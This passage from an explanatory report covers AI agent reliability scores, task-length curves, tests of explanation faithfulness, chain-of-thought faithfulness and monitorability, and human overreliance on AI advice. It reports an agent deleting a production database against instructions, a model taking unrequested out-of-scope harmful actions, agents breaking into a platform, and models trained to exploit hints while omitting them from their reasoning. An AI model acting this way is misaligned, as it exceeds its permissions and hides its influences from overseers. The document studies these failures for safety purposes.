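safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of violations

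This use of "reliability" is broader than in the 2004 taxonomy, where it means continuity of correct service. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands and specified operating conditions. Engineers can't yet specify any of these for agents, because agents encounter arbitrary web pages and instructions. The scores are meant to let engineers compare agents in the meantime. They leave out availability and maintainability, which depend mostly on the servers that run the agent.

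The February version of the study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A later version tested 15, with releases up to May 2026. Both versions used the airline tasks from τ-bench, as well as GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so the main analysis used the other 26.

The protocol called for five runs of each task. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses words. They also ran each task with reworded instructions, injected faults into tool calls, and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model, GPT-4o, looked for violations and judged their severity.

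### Results for older and newer models

Agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the February results, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Agents mostly chose the same types of action each time but performed them in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways.

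Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but several became much less accurate when the researchers reworded a question, especially on GAIA. Rewording may matter more there because a reworded research question can lead an agent to a different web search, while a reworded request to an airline still leads to one of a few possible actions.

Newer models were better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they fail. Their discrimination, or ability to recognise which of their answers were wrong, improved on τ-bench but mostly stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

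Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University conclude that reliability improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy rose steadily. The university publishes scores for individual models, and its pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* give these results for the 26 airline tasks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
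| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Reliability scores are closer together on GAIA. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20.0% accuracy has a reliability of 0.76, and one with 74.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.80.

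### Problems with the scores

Whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on whether gains are measured against the room left for improvement. Claude 3 Haiku started at 20.5% accuracy and could gain almost 80 points, but its reliability started at 0.70 and could gain only 0.30. On the airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5 closed 74% of Claude 3 Haiku's distance from perfect accuracy and 62% of its distance from perfect reliability, which is not a large difference. For the two agents tested on GAIA's open-ended questions, the figures are 68% and 17%. The evidence that reliability lags is therefore much stronger on open-ended questions than in customer service.

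More than four fifths of the reliability gain on the airline tasks came from predictability, which the overall score measures with the Brier score alone. The Brier score used here rises with accuracy, as Ren and colleagues found for language models in general. An agent that always claimed 95% confidence would score 0.28 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's, without getting any better at predicting its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from capability, but the predictability part of the score still mixes the two.

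The published formula for outcome consistency gives every task with mixed results the same score, whether the agent succeeded in one run out of five or in four. This is because it divides each task's variance between runs by p(1 − p), where p is the share of successful runs, and the two quantities are proportional when the only outcomes are success and failure. With five runs the score is −0.25, although all scores should lie between 0 and 1.

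The figures on Princeton's pages fit another formula, 1 − 4p(1 − p), and three runs per task instead of five. If that is how the researchers calculated them, it is possible to work out how many of the 26 tasks each model completed every time:

| | Outcome consistency | Completed in all three runs | Failed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 | 1–3 tasks | 16–18 tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 12–13 tasks | 7–8 tasks |
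| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 18–19 tasks | 2–3 tasks |

Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing. The three models look similar on consistency alone, but an agent that always completes 18 or 19 tasks would be much more useful to an airline than one that always completes at most three.

The good results with faulty tools are also weaker evidence of dependability than they seem. The test selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in the published code each of these calls gets up to three recovery attempts before the agent sees an error. The attempts succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls return an error. An agent could do well on this test and still handle a long outage badly.

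The treatment of severity matters most for safety. GPT-4o scores each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the scores into weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. In GPT-4o's instructions, scores from 6 to 8 are "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion counts these errors as medium. The highest weight is also only four times the lowest, so one deleted database counts as much as four minor, easily corrected mistakes.

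Averaging also hides rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of cases should not get a high safety score, so they keep safety out of the overall average. But their safety formula still gives such an agent a score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99.

This problem affects GPT-5.5's safety score, which was 0.96 even though its violations had an average severity of 0.60. That average is above the weight for a medium violation, so at least one violation must have received the highest weight. A company that wants to use an agent would learn more from the number of severe violations and a description of each. If an agent had no severe violations in this test's 78 runs, the 3/n rule would only show that its true rate is probably below 4%.

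The study also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold could give different results, and that agents may be less consistent when developers leave randomness on.

### Recovery, control and errors in the test itself

Suppose two airlines use AI agents that each cancel the wrong booking once in a thousand requests. One airline's software detects the error within a minute and restores the seat. The other airline finds out only when the passenger arrives at the airport, and the passenger misses the flight. The agents break the same rule equally often, but the second airline's errors cause more harm because they are detected later.

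*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds recoverability to the four dimensions to capture this difference. Recoverability covers whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Testers can measure the average time to detect and repair a failure, how often a rollback restores the earlier state, and the share of unsafe actions that a control blocks before they have an outside effect. These figures depend on the whole system, so an airline could improve them without changing the model.

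The survey's sixth dimension is governability, which is whether an organisation can audit and restrict an agent over time. This matters most for agents with a lasting memory. If an airline's agent stores an outdated refund rule, for example, the airline needs to find out which decisions relied on the rule and delete every copy of it.

Pan and colleagues also define success more strictly. An agent passes the repeated-run test only if every run leaves the correct data behind and has no side effects. But an agent that asks a person for help when it lacks the information it needs has behaved reliably. GAIA would mark this response as a failure because it contains no answer. The survey also counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it through unsound reasoning, though testers can apply this rule only when the agent's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

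Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected, because agents built on the same model often fail together. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying the agents' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

The test can be unreliable too. Rankings of agents change with the selection of tasks, their difficulty, the running time and the judge. For example, if one agent is better at cancellations and another at refunds, the winner depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. Pan and colleagues recommend a statistical analysis that separates the effects of the agent, the task and the interaction between them. They also want developers to report a failure rate with the exact version of the test that produced it.

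Faulty tasks in τ-bench can make agents look less dependable than they are. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that handles a request correctly and is confident about it looks overconfident. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that almost all agents scored better on predictability and safety after the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures what agents can do by the length of the task. It records how long skilled people take for a range of tasks, most of them in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

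p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds 80% of the time at a task length of h × 4^(−1/β).

METR's estimates for two models released in November 2025 show how far apart the two lengths can be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% length of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% length of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% length, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% length, at 32 minutes.

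A user who needs the agent to be right four times out of five should therefore give it much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests. But the gap does not show that the agent is erratic, because each curve combines many tasks. A success rate of 80% at 27 minutes could mean that the agent has an 80% chance of success on every task or that it always fails on the same fifth of them. Agents A and C differ in the same way, and distinguishing them requires repeated runs.

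The curve is also a poor guide to higher success rates. Extended to 99%, it would give Claude Opus 4.5 a task length of about seven seconds, but that number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit.

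### Why a more capable agent can be more dangerous

The warehouse truck's network can only send a stop signal or fail to send one. If it gets better at detecting people, the truck becomes safer, because the harm a mistake can do stays the same. When a general-purpose agent gets better, however, its mistakes can have wider effects.

A more accurate agent can lead to more uncaught errors, partly because people trust it with more. Suppose an airline's agent drafts 1,000 refunds a month and gets 10% of them wrong, and a clerk catches 95 of the 100 errors, so five wrong refunds go out. The airline then buys an agent that gets only 2% wrong and lets it pay refunds without a check. Now 20 wrong refunds go out each month, although the new agent makes a fifth as many mistakes.

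In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), researchers at Princeton University warn the US government that unreliability matters more as agents take more consequential actions, and that rollback, the ability to undo an action, is especially important where nobody checks the action first. Unlike a model that can only suggest code, an agent can delete data by itself. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

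The other reason is that a more capable agent can complete harmful actions at which a weaker one would fail. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of two OpenAI models. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber-safety filters switched off. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested harmful action against targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

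These figures count only completed actions, so GPT-6 Astra may have tried more often, succeeded more often when it tried, or both. The rates show that a newer model can go beyond its task more often than its predecessor, but they don't predict how often customers would see such behaviour, because the filters were off and the environment was artificial. Similar behaviour has affected real systems, most prominently in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

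### Does reliability improve with capability anyway?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model that gets everything right is also consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Some people therefore expect models to become reliable simply by becoming more capable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, but point out that agents are far from it.

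Several trends support the objection. On the airline tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 64% for Claude 3 Haiku to 6% for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at many more tasks. The length of tasks that agents can complete is also growing quickly at both the 50% and 80% success rates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the 50% length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that METR's 80% length doubles every 4.2 months. The two estimates come from different analyses, so they don't establish that the 80% length is growing more slowly.

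Other results don't fit the objection. Discrimination on GAIA did not improve with newer models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points, but the share of runs without a violation went from 94.9% to 93.6%. That difference of about one run is too small to show a decline, but there is no sign of improvement.

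How much further agents have to improve depends on their use. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that works alone where the stakes are high needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its unpredictability stops mattering. They calculate that a straight-line projection of the current trend would reach perfect reliability in about three years. However, they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, in which case progress would slow well before that. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, and 300,000 for 99.999%, so a benchmark with 26 tasks is far too small for either.

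The objection is mostly right about the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, which tends to rise with capability. It is much weaker for recognizing wrong answers and limiting the damage from failures. Users also rarely keep the tasks fixed, since they buy a better agent to give it harder work. An airline that switches to a new model could rerun its old tests, several times per task, before giving the agent any new permissions.

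## Testing whether explanations match the model

Test results show how often an AI agent fails, but to repair it, engineers also need to know why, and they often rely on an explanation. Suppose an airline's AI agent refuses a refund and writes that the ticket was non-refundable. If it actually refused because the customer wrote in Spanish, an engineer who believes the explanation will look for the fault in the wrong place. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change something in the model or its input and check whether the explanation and the output change as they should.

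### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | How engineers get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | They build the model from a few rules or weights that a person can check | The model grows too large to read |
| Feature attribution | They calculate a score for how much each part of the input mattered | The scores do not match how the model behaves |
| Analysis of internal representations | They look for patterns in the network's internal numbers that correspond to concepts | The patterns look meaningful but play no part in the model's work |
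| Written reasoning | A language model writes out steps before its answer | The text leaves out something that influenced the answer |

A model that people can read needs no separate explanation. If the truck's rule is "stop when the laser measures less than three metres", anyone can see why it stopped. But few models stay that simple. ISO/IEC warns that even decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. Some tools can reduce such a tree to a size that experts can review.

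People cannot read AI models directly, so they use attribution scores, internal patterns and written reasoning to explain them. These explanations can be wrong, so they have to be tested against the model.

### An attribution example

Suppose a simple model gives every object in front of the truck a stop score of 3 × size + speed. An object of size 0.5 that moves at speed 2 gets a score of 3.5. One way to explain this score is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each input changes. The gradient is 3 for size and 1 for speed, so size seems to matter more. Another way is to multiply each gradient by the input's value. This gives 1.5 for size and 2 for speed, so speed seems to matter more.

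Both are correct answers to different questions. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the products divide the 3.5 points between the two inputs.

The products add up to the difference between this score and the score of a baseline, here an object with size and speed zero. Attribution methods with this property are called complete. Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are complete even for complicated networks. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. SHAP averages the effect of adding each input to many combinations of the others. The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of size 0.5 and speed 0, size would get an attribution of 0 and speed would still get 2.

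For a camera image, the inputs are pixels, and the scores form a heat map.

### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it reveals nothing about the link between scans and diagnoses.

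The plain gradient and GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the parameters became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines and needs no trained model. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because people assume the network also attended to the bird.

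After randomization, Integrated Gradients still produced similar-looking maps, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched. A person looking only at the brightness of the map would have missed the change in sign.

Later work showed that these tests are less decisive than they seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which are closer to the truck's network than the image classifiers in the original study.

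Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a map of random noise does very well in the parameter randomization test. The test scores a map by how much it changes when the network's parameters are randomized, and random noise changes every time, even though it has nothing to do with the network.

A faithful map can also do badly on a test that randomizes a network's upper layers. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both before and after the randomization, so the two maps will look partly alike. In some networks, shortcuts also carry signals around the randomized layers, and the outputs themselves stay similar.

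The original argument still holds for methods that ignore the model completely, and Binder and colleagues do not dispute this. But engineers should not rank methods by how much their maps change.

### Hiding parts of the input

Binder and colleagues also used an occlusion test. They replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy, starting with the parts that had the highest attribution scores, and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. If the attribution map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomization test.

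Occlusion is the more useful of the two for safety work because it measures an effect on the output. Engineers could use it to check the red outline on the truck's screen by blurring the packaging film in the recorded images and running the images through the network again. If the network still sends a stop signal, the film was not necessary for the stop.

The film may still have mattered. If the film and the glare on the floor were each enough to trigger a stop, hiding only one would not prevent it, and the engineers would have to hide both. Blurring also produces images unlike those in the training data, so the network may react to the blur itself.

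### What attribution scores cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that testing alone cannot make some popular methods reliable. To see why with a single input, suppose three models each compute a stop score from the brightness of one image patch. The actual brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0 (black). Each score changes linearly between the values in the table and keeps the same slope beyond 0.5.

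| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.25 | Score at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |

When a model has only one input, a complete method has to assign that input the whole difference between the actual score and the baseline score. All three models therefore get an attribution of 0.5, although they each react differently to a brighter patch, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model they have.

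The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
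- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of straight pieces like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attribution can reliably determine how the model behaves near the input. Suppose a hospital uses such a rule to check whether a network reacts to a watermark on X-ray images. If the rule returns "yes" with at least 90% probability for every network that reacts, it also returns "yes" with at least 90% probability for some networks that ignore the watermark. The hospital could do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

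Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took SHAP-type scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival in a trial. Near-zero scores do not generally justify that conclusion.

To test whether real networks behave like the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

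The theorem does not apply when the model is known to be simple. For the linear stop score above, attribution gives the right answer. The gradient is also reliable for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, engineers can vary the input many times and watch the output, which works for any model with a known limit on how fast its output can change.

The number of trials this approach needs grows steeply with the number of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether changing inputs by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting such an effect for a single input, but ten inputs that may act together require about 20,000 trials. A camera image has far too many pixels to test this way, so engineers need a narrower question, such as whether the packaging film affects the stop signal.

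### Looking for concepts inside a network

Researchers can also study the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output. In one layer of the small language model Gemma 2 2B, each piece of text produces a list of 2,304 numbers. Single numbers rarely correspond to one concept, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

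x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a pattern, and each z is the strength of its pattern. Most strengths are zero at any given moment. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the use of many patterns at once. Researchers then label each pattern, for example as "legal terms", based on the texts that activate it.

Safety researchers hope to find patterns that correspond to deception, for example, and raise an alarm when they become active. This works only if the model really uses those patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer because they had created the patterns themselves. They made 3,200 patterns and combined about 20 at a time. Some patterns appeared about once in 16 samples and others as rarely as once in 300,000.

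Four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true patterns, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the patterns they found were among the most common. Missing a rare pattern adds little to the average error, so training does little to correct the omission. This is a serious limitation for detecting unsafe behaviour if that behaviour is rare.

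Nobody knows the true patterns in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts held at or near random values. The partly random versions did about as well on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well researchers could use their patterns to make targeted changes to the model.

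The results show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence, but not that all the patterns are meaningless. In one version, patterns could still move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, so they could have learned something real. The artificial data also rest on the assumption that networks store concepts as simple sums of patterns.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by randomizing the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, the patterns from a model with random parameters were about as easy to interpret as those from a trained one. Engineers would therefore need to test a "deception" pattern on known cases of deception and honest behaviour, counting both misses and false alarms, before relying on it as an alarm.

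### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

Many language models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers can read this text without special tools, but it may not match how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how researchers detect mismatches from a model's behaviour alone. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

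Researchers can also cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part they changed.

A 2025 Anthropic study, described in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), altered the question instead, giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If the model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

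The study also trained models in settings where they could earn a reward by exploiting a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This finding matters more for safety than the main result because it suggests training can change what a model does without changing what it writes.

Young repeated the main experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. He used 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs with a hint. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. As a second measure, he searched the text for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often six of the 12 models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning when it had influenced their answer.

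| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Model size made little difference to the measured rate, which depends heavily on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledgment. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A developer who reports a single faithfulness rate should therefore also report the hints and the method used to judge acknowledgment.

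How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged a hint from an unauthorised source 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

The last figure may be too low. Extra text in a question can change a model's answer even if the model ignores the hint, and some of these changes will match the hint by chance. In the 5,976 runs that used the claim about an earlier answer, only 650 answers changed to match it. If extra text alone changed 10% of answers, and a third of those changes happened to match the hint, chance would account for about 200 of the 650. Young's formula does not correct for this.

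People who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it than people who also see the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, while the final answer mentioned it about 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A company that wants to detect such influences therefore needs access to the reasoning.

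### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain of thought may not have to be completely faithful to be useful for safety. If an agent needs a long series of steps to delete a database, it may have to write the plan down, and an observer can then stop it even if the text omits other influences. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer, often another language model, can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing.

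*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that builds on the hint experiments:

monitorability = min(share of successes that the monitor flags / share of successes due to the hint, 1)

Suppose a model passes a test in 50 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one. The hint then accounts for 30 of the 80 successes (37.5%). If the monitor flags 24 of the 80 (30%) as dependent on the hint, the score is 0.30/0.375 = 0.8.

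The score does not penalize false alarms. A monitor that flagged all 80 successes would score 1, although 50 of them would probably have happened anyway. A company that monitors its agents would also need to know how often the monitor flags harmless work, because staff who get too many false alarms may stop checking the alerts.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models from 2025 scored high on difficult tasks. But a high score doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a model could take an answer from a hint and then write a complete, readable argument for it. Emmons and colleagues say that their measure cannot replace tests with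 models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

High scores may not last as models change. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models.

### Does explainability reduce performance?

ISO/IEC's claim that explainability sometimes reduces performance is fairly cautious, because it attributes the cost to the limits of current methods.

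Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, disputes a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. She also objects to explaining a complex model after the fact, because the explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

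Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared readable models that add up a separate curve for each input with common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, and found no strict trade-off. This supports Rudin for tabular data. It provides little evidence about camera images, where a single pixel means almost nothing and nobody can write a short rule for recognising a person.

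The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Replacing the truck's camera network with a readable rule, such as stopping for anything within three metres, could cause many needless stops. Adding a heat map to the network would not change how many people it detects, but the heat map might be wrong. Engineers who want to keep the network's performance therefore have to spend more effort testing the explanation.

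Readability can also make up for a small loss of accuracy. An engineer who can see that a rule uses too short a braking distance can correct it before anyone gets hurt, but the same fault in a neural network might go unnoticed until a test or an accident reveals it.

For language models, the trade-off may depend on how developers build and train them. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training or architecture could make reasoning harder to monitor. If a new design solved harder problems by doing more of its reasoning without writing it down, its developer would have to decide whether the gain was worth losing a way to notice unsafe plans.

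## Experiments on people who use AI explanations

Even a faithful explanation improves safety only if it changes what people do. The usual argument is that a person who sees why a system made a decision will notice a bad reason and overrule the decision, and the AI Act's rules on human oversight partly depend on this. Researchers test this argument by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, showing explanations to only some of the people, and counting how many wrong answers each group accepts.

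### Measuring whether people catch errors

Suppose an airline's AI agent proposes decisions on 100 refund requests, and 80 of the decisions are right and 20 are wrong. A clerk accepts or reverses each decision without seeing the agent's reasons, then reviews a similar batch with the reasons included.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals that the clerk reverses | 8 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
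| Wrong proposals that the clerk accepts | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 84 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. The reasons make the clerk accept more proposals, both correct and wrong. Since most proposals are correct, her accuracy rises from 82% to 84%, but she lets through 14 errors instead of 10. If an experiment measured only accuracy, the explanations would appear to be a success, even though the clerk has become worse at catching errors.

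People sometimes agree with an AI's wrong answer by coincidence. A person who ignores the AI and guesses between two options will agree with its wrong answers half the time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a task with four possible answers, where guessing produces agreement only a quarter of the time.

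The AI and the people should also be about equally good at the task. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list eight earlier studies of explanations in which the AI alone did better than the people it advised. In one, on nutrition, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have done slightly better by accepting all its answers without reading any explanations.

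### Showing people the whole model

If people can see how a model works, they might be able to predict where it will go wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated apartment prices in New York using a simple formula. Some saw the formula itself, while others saw only the price it predicted. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount.

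The most important test used a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula overpriced the apartment because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Anyone who could see the formula could work this out. People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what price the model would predict. But in three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula corrected its error less than people who saw only the price.

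| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Smaller correction, by 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller correction, by 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller correction without the warning, by 0.37; no significant difference with it |

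(The effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics. They are small to moderate.)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. People busy with the formula may not notice that an apartment is unusual. The last two experiments fit this explanation, because the harm disappeared when people had already looked at each apartment themselves, and again when a message pointed out the unusual ones.

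People with the model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without it. But for another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model did better, probably because the model's high prediction raised the other group's estimates.

A warning that the camera image looks unlike the training data might therefore help the warehouse truck's supervisor more than a view of the network's inner workings. The experiment's warning worked well partly because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real truck would have to detect unusual scenes itself and could miss some.

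### Explaining individual answers

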